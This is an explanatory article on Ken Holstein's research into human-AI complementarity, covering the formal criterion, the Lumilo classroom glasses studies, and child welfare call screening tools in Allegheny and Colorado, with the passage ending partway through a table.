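# Ken Holstein on human-AI complementarity and the case against automation-first design

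## What human-AI complementarity means and where the idea came from

Human-AI complementarity occurs when a person and an AI system working together do better than either would alone. Researchers also call it complementary performance or synergy. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) gives the current form of the claim, that a person supported by an AI system can make better decisions than either could alone. Lenders, hospitals and courts already combine human and machine judgment. *A Taxonomy of Human and ML Strengths in Decision-Making to Investigate Human-ML Complementarity* (Rastogi, Liu and colleagues, 2022) notes that organisations often do so expecting such a gain, though the evidence for it is mixed.

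Ken Holstein, a co-author of that paper, is an assistant professor in the Human-Computer Interaction Institute at Carnegie Mellon University and leads its Co-Augmentation, Learning, and AI (CoALA) Lab. The group studies teaching, social work, health care, design and content moderation. In an undated interview, *Emerging Trends in HCI with Ken Holstein*, Holstein says these fields all involve highly social, creative or care-based work in which people will probably always have a role. Much of the research is joint, and a student or colleague is often the first author.

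Holstein's central claim is that designers of AI for skilled work should aim for complementarity, and that most currently fail to achieve it. In the abstract of an MIT talk, *Designing for complementarity in AI-augmented work*, Holstein observes that such systems are usually introduced with a promise to overcome human limitations and biases. The AI's judgments are likely to be imperfect and biased too, though perhaps in different ways from a person's. Combining the two can help only if their mistakes differ, because each might then catch some of the other's.

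### A condition and a result

Complementary strengths are differences between a person and an AI system that a good combination could use. One may have information the other lacks, pursue a goal the other ignores, reason differently, or be able to take an action the other cannot. For example, a doctor who examines a patient learns things that are not available to a model given only the scan. Such differences make complementarity possible but do not guarantee it, since the doctor might defer to the model whenever they disagree. In *Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration*, Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2024) make the same distinction between the "complementarity potential" of a pairing and the "complementarity effect" it achieves.

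Confusing the two leads to bad inferences in both directions. A list of things people do well is not evidence that people improve on a model's decisions. We may also learn little about the idea from a failed experiment if the person and the model had no complementary strengths to begin with. Rastogi and colleagues complain that this is common. Some studies put untrained online workers on tasks that require expertise, and others give people only the information the model already has. A failure under those conditions is weak evidence about how an experienced social worker would do with a model.

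Augmentation is a weaker result, in which a person does better with the AI than without it, whether or not the AI alone would have done better. Hemmer and colleagues point out that many studies have shown human-AI teams beating unaided people, often without comparing the team to the AI alone. That comparison is important to Holstein's argument because, where there is only augmentation, an employer who cares only about the score would do better to remove the person.

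### The formal criterion

Rastogi and colleagues put the definition into symbols. A policy, written π, is a rule that assigns an action to each case: it takes in the features of the case and returns a decision. The person working alone follows the policy π_H, and the machine-learning model alone follows π_M. The plain π is the joint policy, the rule that the two of them follow in combination. F is an evaluation function, which takes a whole policy and returns a single number for the quality of its decisions, higher being better. The joint policy is complementary if and only if

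F(π) > max{F(π_H), F(π_M)}

The term on the right is the larger of the two solo scores, so the pair must score strictly higher than its better member does alone.

F could measure accuracy, but it could also measure time saved, harm avoided or fairness between groups. It may differ both from what the person is trying to achieve and from the objective that developers gave the model. In an example from the same paper, bankers may care about keeping a relationship with a client as well as about the risk of default. The model might well look better than the banker if F covers only defaults, but the banker could look better if F also covers client relationships.

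This flexibility suits Holstein's case, because much of what a teacher or social worker does is hard to capture in a single prediction. But someone who picks F after seeing the results can make almost any partnership look like a success, so the criterion is a real test only if F is chosen beforehand.

### An invented example

In a made-up example, a person and an AI system each judge the same 100 yes-or-no cases, and F is the number of correct answers. The person alone gets 80 right and the AI alone gets 85. If the two together get 83, that is only augmentation, because they do better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone. If they get 90, that is complementarity, because they do better than either one alone.

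If the pair's final answer is always either the person's or the AI's, the pair will get wrong any case that both get wrong. The person makes 20 errors and the AI makes 15, so whether the pair can reach 90 depends first on how many of those errors are on the same cases.

| Errors they share | Cases both get right | Cases on which they disagree | Best possible joint score | Disagreements to settle correctly for a score of 90 |
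|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 80 | 5 | 85 | impossible |
| 10 | 75 | 15 | 90 | all 15 |
| 5 | 70 | 25 | 95 | 20 of 25 |
| 0 | 65 | 35 | 100 | 25 of 35 |

In the top row, the person is also wrong on every case the AI gets wrong. The person therefore can't correct any of the AI's errors, and the pair can do no better than follow the AI every time. The pair can score 90 only if the person is right on at least 5 of the AI's 15 misses.

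Besides making different errors, the pair has to know whom to follow when they disagree. In the row with 5 shared errors, the human and the AI disagree on 25 cases, and the AI is right on 15 of those. Always siding with the AI gives a score of 85, while tossing a coin over each disagreement gives 82.5 on average. A pair that scores 83 has settled 13 of its 25 disagreements correctly, which is hardly better than the coin, and a pair that scores 90 has settled 20 correctly. These two pairs have the same complementary strengths and differ only in how well they choose whom to follow.

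The coin gives 82.5 in every row of the table because it averages the two solo scores. So a person with no skill in judging the AI's advice can still improve on 80, provided the AI is the more accurate of the two. That is a reason to be unimpressed when a study reports only augmentation.

The assumption that the pair must pick one of two answers is a simplification. Rastogi and colleagues describe the joint decision on each case as a weighted average of the person's and the model's answers, with weights between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. The example above gives all the weight to one side, which is called routing. With numerical estimates, both sides can also get some weight. If the person guesses 90 and the AI guesses 110 for a quantity that is really 100, an equal blend is exactly right although both guesses were wrong. Hemmer and colleagues likewise count gains from picking the better member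 on each case separately from gains that emerge only when the two work on a case together.

### Earlier versions of the idea

The hope of combining human and machine abilities is about as old as interactive computing. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) compared the partnership to that of the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it and depends on it for food. People would set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results, and computers would do the routine work. He had slight evidence for this division. In 1957 he tracked his own working hours and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, which meant finding information, calculating and plotting graphs. In one case he spent hours converting the results of six experiments to a common measure and then needed only a few seconds to see the answer.

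Licklider also described an arrangement he did not want, found in some large computer systems of the time, where the human operators did whatever had proved infeasible to automate and were there "more to help than to be helped". He called these systems "semi-automatic", meaning that their builders had set out to automate everything and had fallen short.

He conceded that machines would eventually outdo the human brain in most of its functions, but he defended symbiosis as the best arrangement until then, which might be 10 years or 500.

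Engelbart (1962), in *Augmenting Human Intellect*, aimed to increase a person's capability to approach a complex problem, understand it and solve it. He studied the trained person together with that person's language, methods and tools, and thought that changing one part could reorganise the rest. For example, he imagined a typewriter with a stylus that could copy passages from old drafts. It would let a writer type faster, and would also make it practical to write down thoughts in any order and rearrange them later, and so to handle more complicated arguments. Engelbart borrowed the word "synergism" from biologists to describe how organised parts achieve more together than separately. He mostly compared a person with better tools to the same person without them, which would now be called augmentation. In 1962 there was little reason to ask whether the computer would do better without the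 person.

By the 2000s that question had become practical, and researchers were working on how to decide which cases should go to a person and which to a machine. Horvitz and Paek (2007), in *Complementary computing*, studied a Microsoft telephone system that tried to recognise the name a caller spoke, out of more than twenty thousand, and connect the call. It succeeded in 45% of roughly 60,000 logged sessions. Callers asked for an operator in another 25% and hung up in 13%. Horvitz and Paek trained models on these logs to predict, at each step of a call, how it would end and how long it would take. Their policy transfers the caller to a receptionist as soon as the expected time left with the machine exceeds the expected time to wait for and get help from a person. In simulations on callers who had eventually asked for an operator, the policy transferred all of them early when there was no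 queue, and fewer as the queue grew. Here F is time, and the policy directly addresses the problem of whom to follow. Horvitz and Paek assumed that a receptionist always gives immediate and accurate help.

Kamar (2016), in *Directions in Hybrid Intelligence*, generalised the approach, arguing that designers should build AI systems that can call on human intelligence when they need it, rather than systems that function alone. Such a system needs a model of its own competence and another of its human helpers. One example decided how many volunteers should classify each image in Galaxy Zoo, a citizen-science project on galaxies. It matched the best accuracy of the original project with only 47% of the original participants. This approach treats people as a resource to be used sparingly. Kamar recognised its limits and argued that critical applications would need people as partners in the longer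 term. The driver of a semi-autonomous car, for example, does not wait for the car to ask before acting.

### What Holstein's version adds

Holstein and Aleven (2021), in *Designing for human–AI complementarity in K-12 education*, cite all four works and make three recommendations. Practitioners should help frame the problem, not just try out a finished tool. Researchers should measure how people and AI make decisions together in real settings, with authentic tasks and people who know the job. The field should also develop a theory of complementarity that explains which strengths people and AI each have in a given context.

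The first two are the larger departure. Horvitz and Paek chose the goal themselves, the shortest time to a connected call, and tested their policy in simulations built from call records. That seems reasonable for a telephone directory, where few people would dispute what a good outcome is. It is much less safe in a classroom or a social work office, where choosing F is much of the difficulty and the people doing the work may know about goals and constraints that no log contains. The example above also shows why real settings matter. Whether a pair can tell whom to follow depends on what the particular person knows and has time to notice, and a laboratory task with substitutes for the experts can easily change both.

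Holstein also differs from Licklider on how long the arrangement can last. The University of Pittsburgh's biographical note, *Ken Holstein, PhD*, describes the lab's subject as forms of work "projected to resist full automation". That is a forecast, and meeting the criterion today does not guarantee it. If the invented AI's score rose from 85 to 97 while the person's stayed at 80, the two would disagree on 23 cases even if they shared no errors. The AI would be right on 20 of those, so the pair would have to settle at least 21 of the 23 correctly to outperform the AI alone. When the task and the measure of success stay fixed, complementarity gets harder to achieve as the AI improves. Holstein's position is strongest where the person can do something that the model cannot, or where a good outcome includes things that the model does not predict.

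"Automation-first design" is a label for the approach Holstein argues against, not his own phrase. It means starting with the human tasks a machine could take over and fitting the workers in afterwards. The interview comes closest to this idea in two examples of how workplace AI goes wrong. One is trying to automate something that people do much better than AI systems, and the other is introducing a system that makes it harder for people to do what they do best. Licklider's semi-automatic systems are an early case of this approach, since the human jobs in them were whatever the engineers could not eliminate.

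Holstein and Aleven expect AI to take over "routine parts of practitioners' work" and welcome this because it frees time for activities that practitioners find more meaningful. They do not object to automation as such, and their own case study concerns classrooms where software already does part of the teaching. The disagreement is over who decides which parts are routine, and on what evidence. Licklider identified the routine parts of his work by observing himself. Holstein and Aleven would ask practitioners and then check the answers in pilot studies, since teachers, too, can be wrong about where their attention does the most good.

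## Teachers and AI tutors in the classroom, 2017 to 2021

An AI tutor is software that follows a student's steps through a problem and adapts its hints and exercises to them. Several meta-analyses that Holstein and Aleven cite found that such tutors can help students learn more than other forms of instruction do. But developers built the software for students and gave much less thought to the teacher in the room. Each student may be on a different problem, which frees the teacher to walk around and help individuals but makes it hard to know what any one student is doing.

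The software's pacing also causes problems. Many AI tutors keep a student on a skill until the student has mastered it, but teachers are under pressure to keep the class roughly on schedule. Holstein, McLaren and Aleven explain in *Designing for Complementarity* (2019) that teachers often manually move slower students ahead, even though they know this may harm the students' learning.

### Designing Lumilo

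For his doctoral project at Carnegie Mellon, Holstein worked with Vincent Aleven and Bruce McLaren on Lumilo, a tool for teachers in classrooms with AI tutors. Lumilo is a pair of mixed-reality glasses that lay computer graphics over the teacher's view, showing a small icon above each student's head. *Co-Designing a Real-Time Classroom Orchestration Tool to Support Teacher–AI Complementarity* (Holstein, McLaren and Aleven, 2019) describes how they designed it.

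Holstein and his colleagues began by asking five middle-school maths teachers what superpowers they would want in their job. The teachers wrote their ideas on index cards and ranked them. All five wanted to see students' thought processes, to know who was truly stuck, and to know who was almost there and needed only a nudge. The teachers thought many of the students who most needed help were the least likely to raise a hand. "Knowing whether students really know something" ranked below most of the other common ideas. The reports AI tutors give teachers usually centre on estimates of exactly that, so a team that started from the available data would probably have built the wrong tool.

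Teachers' first answers were also an unreliable guide to what they would want from a tool. Four of the five had wanted to know which students were making careless errors, but every teacher in the first mock-up sessions was uncomfortable with a computer judging a student's motivation. Teachers rejected a system that would nudge them to spend less time with some students and more with others. When they later tried more realistic prototypes, they consistently asked for more explicit recommendations about whom to help and how.

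The team devised Replay Enactments to show teachers how an alert would behave over a whole lesson and how often it would be wrong, which a static mock-up could not do. A teacher put on the glasses in an empty computer lab with a name tag at each seat, and the screens replayed, at its original speed, a real 40-minute class in which students had used Lynnette, an AI tutor for linear equations. The teacher walked around, said aloud whom they would help, and acted out what they would say. Halfway through, one teacher said, "I'm acting like [the students are] really here now".

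In five of these sessions, teachers pointed out alerts that fired too easily or missed something, and the researchers adjusted the algorithms between sessions and sometimes during them. For example, the alert for a struggling student started as a threshold on recent errors, but came to cover students who avoided the software's hints and students who had used the hints well and were still stuck.

The team then finalized the design and ran six more replays, measuring how long each teacher stood within four feet of each absent student's seat. Teachers spent more time near the seats of students who had low pre-test scores and those who had gone on to learn least in the original class. Neither the teachers nor Lumilo had access to any test scores. In an earlier study of live classes without the glasses, the researchers found no significant relationship between students' scores and teachers' time,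 although all four teachers said they tried to give most of their time to students they expected to struggle. The comparison is rough because the replays took place in an empty lab and the live classes had different teachers, but it suggests that intending to focus on struggling students was not enough for teachers to do so.

### Working back from the goal

Even if Lumilo changed where teachers went, students might not learn more. Holstein and his co-authors used a method they call Causal Alignment Analysis to link teachers' behaviour to students' learning. The designer starts with a desired outcome, such as better scores on an equation-solving test, and works backwards to a change in student behaviour that would produce it, a change in teacher behaviour that would produce that, and a feature of the tool that would prompt the teacher. For Lumilo, one such chain might be that an icon shows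 who is stuck, teachers visit those students sooner, the students get unstuck sooner, and their scores rise.

Each link is a guess that can be tested against classroom data. Over four pilot studies, with a total of 14 teachers, 15 classrooms and 304 students, the team tracked how teachers divided their time and revised the glasses and these guesses. (The 2019 article counts 18 pilot classrooms.) By the end, according to Holstein and Aleven, Lumilo appeared to direct teachers' attention to where students most needed it.

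### What the glasses show and what the teacher adds

A red question mark appears over a student who seems unlikely to master a skill without help from outside the software. The Hechinger Report's *The psychological impact of student surveillance on learning* describes other alerts, including a "Zzz" after two minutes without work and a warning when a student clicks through hints too fast to be thinking about them. Teachers also asked for a sign that a student was doing well, partly because seeing only bad news would discourage the teachers. Selecting an icon opens a screen with the skills the student is struggling with and examples of recent mistakes. Teachers often used the examples to question the software's diagnosis.

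In one pilot class, Lumilo alerted a teacher that a seventh-grader had done nothing in the software for more than five minutes. The student was playing online video games. The teacher knew this was out of character, asked how the student was feeling, and learned that the student had been through a break-up the weekend before. The teacher offered the student the day off from maths. In another class, Lumilo alerted the teacher that a student might be abusing hints. That also seemed unlike the student, who turned out to be colour-blind and could not tell the green that marked correct answers from the red that marked wrong ones.

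In both cases the software detected the behaviour, and the teacher knew enough about the student to doubt the obvious explanation. The teacher could also do things the software could not, such as excusing a student from work. Both cases clearly show complementary strengths, but they also show that how we judge a teacher's decision depends heavily on how we measure success. The student who took the day off presumably practised less algebra, so the decision would look worse if judged by a maths test.

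Most of the help teachers gave was more ordinary. They spent an average of about 24 seconds on each visit to a student, often just offering encouragement or asking why the student had taken a particular step.

### The classroom experiment

The main experiment involved 343 middle-school students in 18 classrooms, taught by 8 teachers. All the teachers had used AI tutors before and had taught middle-school maths for at least five years. The researchers randomly assigned classrooms to three conditions, balancing the assignment within each teacher's classes. In the first, the teacher walked around as usual without glasses. In the second, the teacher wore a reduced version of Lumilo that could show any student's screen from a distance but gave no alerts or analysis. In the third, the teacher had the full version. The researchers included the reduced version to separate the value of the analytics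 from the effects of novelty or of students knowing that someone was watching.

Students took a 15-minute pre-test on linear equations, worked with Lynnette for two class sessions and then took a 15-minute post-test. The researchers excluded 57 students who missed one or more days, which left 286. They analysed the scores with hierarchical linear models, which account for similarities among students in the same class.

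Students learned more when their teacher had the full Lumilo than in either of the other conditions. Holstein and Aleven report this without effect sizes, but The Hechinger Report adds that more than half of the gain over an ordinary class with an AI tutor also appeared with the reduced glasses, so the analytics account for less than half of it. Students were more diligent when they saw their teacher wearing glasses, whatever the glasses could do. Holstein told the reporter that this effect would probably fade with the novelty, and advised schools against using the study as a reason to monitor students more. Some of the benefit of the reduced glasses may have come from letting the teacher look at distant screens rather than from students feeling watched.

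Teachers using the full glasses also spent much more of their time with students who had low pre-test scores, and those students gained more than similar students in the other two conditions. Students with high pre-test scores did about as well in all three, so the gap at post-test was narrower because the weaker students did better. In the other two conditions, students who started ahead tended to benefit more from the software.

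The change in how teachers spent their time probably caused at least part of the gain, though the experiment does not establish this directly. The researchers randomised the use of the glasses, not teachers' visits to students, and the glasses may also have changed what teachers said during those visits.

### What the experiment proves

Holstein and Aleven say in their abstract that the experiment shows students learn more "when teachers and AI tutors work together during class". The experiment cannot support that claim as worded, because all 18 classrooms had both a teacher and an AI tutor. It compared three ways of combining them, and one was better. This is good evidence that design matters, and it came from real classrooms with experienced teachers, which is rare in this field. However, the experiment does not test the formal criterion for complementarity, which requires scores for the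 teacher alone and for the AI tutor alone.

There is some indirect evidence on both comparisons. Holstein and Aleven call the condition without glasses a high bar, because earlier studies had found that classes with AI tutors outperform other instruction. If those results hold for Lynnette and these schools, a class with Lumilo should also do better than a class taught without the software. Weaker students' scores rose when teachers gave them more of their help, which would be hard to explain if that help added nothing to the software. This suggests that the tutor alone would do worse than the tutor with a teacher. Both inferences seem reasonable, but neither replaces a direct test with the missing groups.

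The experiment was also short, with two sessions on one topic, and 18 classrooms is a small sample when whole classrooms are assigned to conditions. It did not show whether the benefit would last a school year or whether teachers would wear the device. One person who tried it found it too heavy for long periods, according to The Hechinger Report's *These glasses give teachers superpowers*.

### From one tool to a general method

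The Lumilo project helps illustrate two of Holstein and Aleven's recommendations, to involve practitioners and to measure joint decisions in real settings. To involve teachers, the researchers invented a way for people who knew little about AI to experience an algorithm's mistakes and ask for changes. They measured joint decisions by tracking where teachers went as well as asking them questions.

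Consulting only teachers would have missed students' objections to some features that teachers liked. In *Designing for Complementarity*, Holstein and colleagues showed 24 ideas for classroom tools to middle-school teachers and students, and invited both groups to propose alternatives. Teachers liked real-time alerts about frustration and misbehaviour. Students found alerts about their emotions "really creepy", and one described the misbehaviour alerts as "the AI ratting out the child". Students' favourite idea, which students had proposed in response, was for the software to ask a student's permission before passing on certain information. Teachers generally accepted this for information about emotions.

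Teachers had their own objections to being watched. Students and most teachers liked the idea of software that would notice whom a teacher had not visited recently, but one teacher replied, "It's just too much in my business now." Both groups liked an "invisible hand raise" that would let a student ask for help without classmates knowing. Students or teachers can have good reason to dislike a tool that raises test scores, so it matters who helps choose the goals.

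Their third recommendation, a theory of complementarity, was the least developed. Holstein, Aleven and Rummel began to develop one in *A Conceptual Framework for Human–AI Hybrid Adaptivity in Education* (2020), which lists the ways a person and an AI system can help each other adapt teaching to a student. They name four categories of augmentation, and in each, either the person or the AI system can augment the other.

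| What one side improves for the other | AI system helps the teacher | Teacher helps the AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | Prompts a teacher to reconsider a goal that conflicts with good practice | Tells the software about the class schedule |
| Perception | Points out a student who is stuck | Tells the software that a student has difficulties at home |
| Action | Finds practice materials while the teacher coaches a student | Writes new hints for the software to use |
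| Decisions | Suggests whom to help and how | Overrides the software's choice of the next exercise |

Within each category, the help may be temporary or may lead to learning. An alert can improve today's lesson by directing the teacher to the right student. If the teacher also learns from it to spot the same signs unaided, that skill would still be useful without the glasses. The framework also covers how often and when each side adapts. For instance, a teacher can step in during a long pause in a student's typing, while the software is still waiting for an answer.

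Lumilo belongs mainly under perception, with the software helping the teacher. In the break-up case, the teacher learned why the student had stopped working but had no obvious way to tell the AI tutor through the glasses, so the tutor would have kept treating the student as idle. Holstein and colleagues observe that researchers had done less work on helping AI systems perceive what people know, and the table makes such gaps easy to find. They call the table a starting point, which seems right, since it does not predict which combinations will beat the better partner working alone, or by how much.

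### Later tests

Larger trials were slow to follow. The Institute of Education Sciences' *Enhancing Student Learning with an Orchestration Tool for Personalized Teacher-Student Interactions* (2018) describes a US government grant for a study of 60 classrooms and about 1,200 students in Florida. Holstein also planned a large national study of the glasses for April 2020, but it had to be postponed when schools closed for the pandemic.

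How teachers divide their attention is still a problem. A 2026 conference paper by YiChen Yu, Aleven and others found that teachers using AI-powered tutoring tools tend to help the same students repeatedly, as reported in AlphaGalileo's *Teachers Tend to Help the Same Kids Repeatedly When Using AI-Powered Tutoring Tools*. The researchers suggest that dashboards could help teachers divide their time according to their own ideas of fairness and need. This supports the reasoning behind Lumilo, but it provides little evidence about whether a teacher and an AI tutor together outperform either alone.

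Aleven is leading a project on a second version, Lumilo 2, from July 2024 to June 2027. The Institute of Education Sciences' *Effects of Mixed-Reality, Real-Time Analytics Teacher Tools on Teachers and Student Learning* (2024) describes two randomised experiments within a programme of about 60 classrooms. One compares real-time analytics with analytics that stay fixed during the lesson. The other tests the effect of adding recommendations about whom to help and how, which teachers in the original design work first resisted and later requested. The researchers will also measure students' motivation and sense of belonging, which may reveal harms that a maths test would miss.

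Both experiments again compare versions of the tool, and every class has both a teacher and an AI tutor. They could show that the analytics or the recommendations are useful. To test complementarity, researchers would also need some classes that use the AI tutor without a teacher's help, and others where a teacher covers the same material without the AI tutor.

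## Child welfare screening and the sources of complementarity, 2020 to 2023

Holstein and his colleagues built Lumilo themselves, but in child welfare they studied a tool that a government agency was already using. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, runs a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect. Call screeners take the reports and recommend whether to "screen in" each family, the agency's term for investigating them, and a supervisor makes the final decision. State law requires the agency to investigate some reports, including those that allege abuse, and leaves the rest to the workers' discretion.

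Since August 2016, the county has given these workers the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a decision support tool that gives a prediction to a person who makes the final decision. The tool uses administrative records, such as a family's past reports and criminal history, to predict whether the county will remove a child from home within two years, and turns the prediction into a score from 1 (lowest risk) to 20. Removal is a recorded outcome used as a proxy for harm to the child, which is what people care about.

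*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) describes the first version, which the county used until November 2018. That version also predicted whether someone would report the child again, and workers saw the higher of the two scores for the highest-scoring child in the report. Scores of 15 and above counted as high risk. If the removal score reached 18, the default was to investigate, and a supervisor who disagreed had to document the reasons.

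### What the call screeners knew

Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, spent about 37 hours observing and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors. Holstein was the senior author. The workers' main complaint was that they had to judge whether a child was safe now, while the tool predicted what might happen over two years. For example, a truant teenager from a family with a long history of using public services could get a high score, although truancy put nobody in immediate danger.

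Workers also had information the tool lacked, mostly from the phone calls. In one case the score seemed high because the records included the child's father, but the screener knew he was in jail and had no contact with the child. In another the score was low, but the caller had described a worrying relative who was visiting. Workers overrode the tool in both cases. In 2018 the developers added broad allegation categories to the model at workers' request, but a category such as "Parent/Child Conflict" still leaves out most of what a caller says.

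To use this knowledge well, workers needed to know which factors the score already included, but most knew very little about them. The tool's designers had withheld details so that workers could not manipulate the inputs to get the score they wanted. Workers responded by betting on what the score would be, or by running the tool with and without a particular relative to see what changed. They correctly inferred that past reports raised the score. They also thought that adding people to a report raised it, but a larger number of children lowered it. One supervisor had seen a score fall from 14 to 7 on a second run with no apparent change in the inputs.

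Some workers followed the tool even when they thought it was wrong. They knew an analytics team met monthly to discuss how often they overrode it, and they believed there was an unspoken limit. When they sent comments about a score they doubted, the reply often explained why the score was right. So a worker's agreement with the tool isn't reliable evidence that they trusted it or that it matched their own judgment of the case.

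### Racial disparity

Cheng and colleagues compared the workers' actual decisions with a hypothetical policy of investigating every child who scored 15 or more. They found that this policy would have screened in 71% of Black children and 51% of white children, a gap of 20 percentage points. Workers using the tool had a gap of 9 points. The county then supplied a better dataset, and the same team repeated the analysis in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022). The table gives the new figures.

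| Who decides | Black children screened in | White children screened in | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |

The main result still holds. Workers avoided most of the disparity that the tool would have produced alone, but the first row shows that they ended up roughly where they had been before they had it. This is a good reason not to automate the decision, but it is little evidence that the tool made workers fairer.

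The choice of cut-off affects the size of the gap. In the new data, the hypothetical policy would screen in about 59% of Black and white children combined, while the workers screened in about 47%. Investigating only children with a removal score of 18 or more would produce a gap of 11.7 points, still larger than the workers' gap. Equal rates are not necessarily the right goal, since a real difference in risk between two groups could justify different rates of investigation.

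Most workers were not trying to equalise the rates, and one supervisor called the smaller gap "not the intention, just the outcome". The workers distrusted scores that seemed to reflect a family's contact with public services, which is more common among Black families. For example, one child with a score of 20 was already in custody, so the caseworker saw no point in an investigation. But five caseworkers consciously allowed for racial bias in who gets reported.

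For more than a year after the tool's launch, a technical fault caused it to show wrong scores for some reports. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, examined decisions from this period and found further evidence of the workers' judgment, as they often detected and overrode the errors. The fault also complicates the comparison in the table, because the results for the tool alone use corrected scores, while workers had sometimes seen the wrong ones.

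### Accuracy against a proxy

In the first analysis, the tool alone would have been right for 51.0% of children, compared with 46.5% for workers using it. In the new data, the workers were more accurate, at 50.4% compared with 48.4% for the tool. Stapleton and colleagues concluded that they could no longer say which was more accurate. Neither analysis reports how accurate workers were without the tool, so we could not apply the formal criterion for complementarity even if the numbers were stable.

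The numbers may also be a poor measure of whether decisions were correct. Cheng and colleagues counted a decision to investigate as correct if the county removed the child within two years or someone reported the child again within two months, and a decision not to investigate as correct if neither happened. But the decision affects both outcomes. The county is less likely to remove a child whose family it never visits, and nobody can observe what an investigation would have found.

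Judging decisions by whether the child is removed from home can also count a good decision as a mistake. If a worker sends an investigator, the family gets help, and the child stays safely at home with no further reports, the worker is scored as wrong. Stapleton and colleagues compare this to scoring a player at a game "they are not actually playing". The objection is sound, but it also means that we need some other measure before we can say that the workers' decisions are good.

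### The case for the tool

The county says it adopted the tool to miss fewer children at risk, to avoid intrusive investigations of families where maltreatment is unlikely, and to make workers' use of data more consistent. In May 2024, Allegheny County DHS (2024) still described the tool as part of call screening and said that screeners always keep their discretion. The county was more open than most agencies. *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021) notes that the county's work on the tool included an ethical analysis before the launch and an independent evaluation afterwards. According to Cheng and colleagues, that evaluation found that accuracy improved for children whom workers screened in and may have fallen slightly for those they screened out.

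The Centre for Social Data Analytics' *Using a Machine Learning Tool to Support High-Stakes Decisions in Child Protection* presents the tool as a successful example of human-centred design. Holstein's group disagrees. Kawakami, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *AI Failure Loops in Devalued Work*, write that the tool's creators asked for workers' views only after they had built the model, and then mainly to check that workers had understood a short training session.

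The best evidence that such tools can help comes from a randomised trial in a large Colorado county. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together*, studied 4,681 children between November 2020 and March 2022. The tool was similar to Allegheny's. It also gave a score from 1 to 20 for the risk of removal within two years, and it did not use the current allegation. A team of about five social workers discussed each report, and the researchers randomised which families' scores the team could see.

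Grimon and Mills judged the results by hospital records, which neither the tool nor the workers had. An index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment was 0.05 standard deviations lower for children whose teams could see the score (p = 0.046). Their hospital admissions for injury were 21% lower, though that estimate is less certain (p = 0.068). Grimon and Mills found no effect on removals or repeat reports, the outcomes the Allegheny models predicted, but the trial was too small to detect even large effects on removals. An evaluation that relied on those proxies might well have missed the benefit.

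The teams achieved this without following the score. They investigated about as many families as they did without it, and no more of the high-scoring ones. Many of those families already had open cases or recent investigations, so another visit might have added little. Notes from the discussions suggest that the score led teams to think more about how a family's circumstances had changed. Teams with the tool also investigated low-scoring Black children at rates closer to those for other children, although the sample included only 170 Black children. The tool seems to have offset a disparity in the workers' decisions, the reverse of Allegheny, where workers had offset a disparity in the tool.

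The trial directly shows augmentation, since workers did better with the tool than without it. It had no group in which the tool decided alone, which would have been illegal and impractical. Grimon and Mills used statistical estimates to compare workers using the tool with the tool alone, and concluded that the workers would probably do better. Half of the evidence for complementarity is therefore experimental and half depends on a statistical model, which is still more than the Lumilo experiment could provide.

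It is less clear why Colorado's workers did so well. They were trained with worked examples, knew what kinds of information went into the score, and were never required to investigate because of a score. These conditions are consistent with the complaints from Allegheny, but the trial did not vary them, so it cannot show which ones mattered.

### Where complementary strengths come from

Rastogi, Liu, Holstein and Heidari tried to describe in general terms how a person and a model might differ. Their taxonomy divides a decision into four parts, and the table gives an example of each from call screening.

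| Part of the decision | How a person and a model may differ | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Task definition | They have different objectives or define the outcome differently | The screener judges whether a child is safe now, and the tool predicts removal within two years |
| Input | They have different information and past experience | The caller mentions a visiting relative who is not in the records |
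| Internal processing | They have different beliefs about causes, notice different things and search for an answer differently | The screener suspects that parents in a custody dispute are reporting each other, and the tool counts the reports as signs of risk |
| Output | They differ in the actions they can take and in explanation, expression of uncertainty, consistency and speed | The screener can phone someone to learn more, and the tool can only give a score |

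These examples all favour the person, partly because they come from research on workers' experiences. The tool also has strengths under the same headings. It does not get tired, and it can summarise hundreds of variables in moments, while screeners struggle to use a family's history systematically.

The taxonomy covers only decisions that depend entirely on predicting an outcome. Call screening does not quite fit, because a worker also has to consider whether an investigation would help. The Colorado results suggest that this question matters a great deal, since outcomes improved without more investigations of the families at highest predicted risk.

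Language models have also weakened parts of the taxonomy since 2022. The clearest case is input, because a language model can read case notes or call transcripts. The Colorado tool could not use the text of allegations for an administrative reason: the county did not upload it to the state's servers. Grimon and Mills analysed the teams' notes with sentence transformers, language models that represent the meaning of a sentence as numbers. Language models can also give reasons in ordinary words, which Rastogi and colleagues listed as something people generally do better. But the models may give different answers to the same question, so they lose some of the consistency that the taxonomy credits to machines.

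Language models do less to eliminate the other differences. They cannot read information that nobody has written down. And if developers train a model to predict whether a child will be removed from home, better reading will improve that prediction, which may still not be what the screener needs to know.

### Two ways to combine judgments

For each case i, with features X_i, the weighted average that Rastogi and colleagues use for a joint decision is

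π(X_i) = w_H π_H(X_i) + w_M π_M(X_i)

Here w_H is the weight on the person's judgment and w_M = 1 − w_H is the weight on the model's. Both can change from case to case. If a worker scored a family's risk at 4 out of 10 and a model scored it at 8, a human weight of 0.3 would give a combined score of 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 8 = 6.8.

Across-instance complementarity means routing some cases to the person and others to the model. Its measure is the variance of the human weight over all cases:

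c_across = average of (w_H − mean w_H)²

Within-instance complementarity means blending both judgments on the same case. Its measure is highest when the two weights are equal:

c_within = 1 − average of (w_H − w_M)²

The paper illustrates both measures with four cases.

| Human weights on the four cases | Within | Across |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
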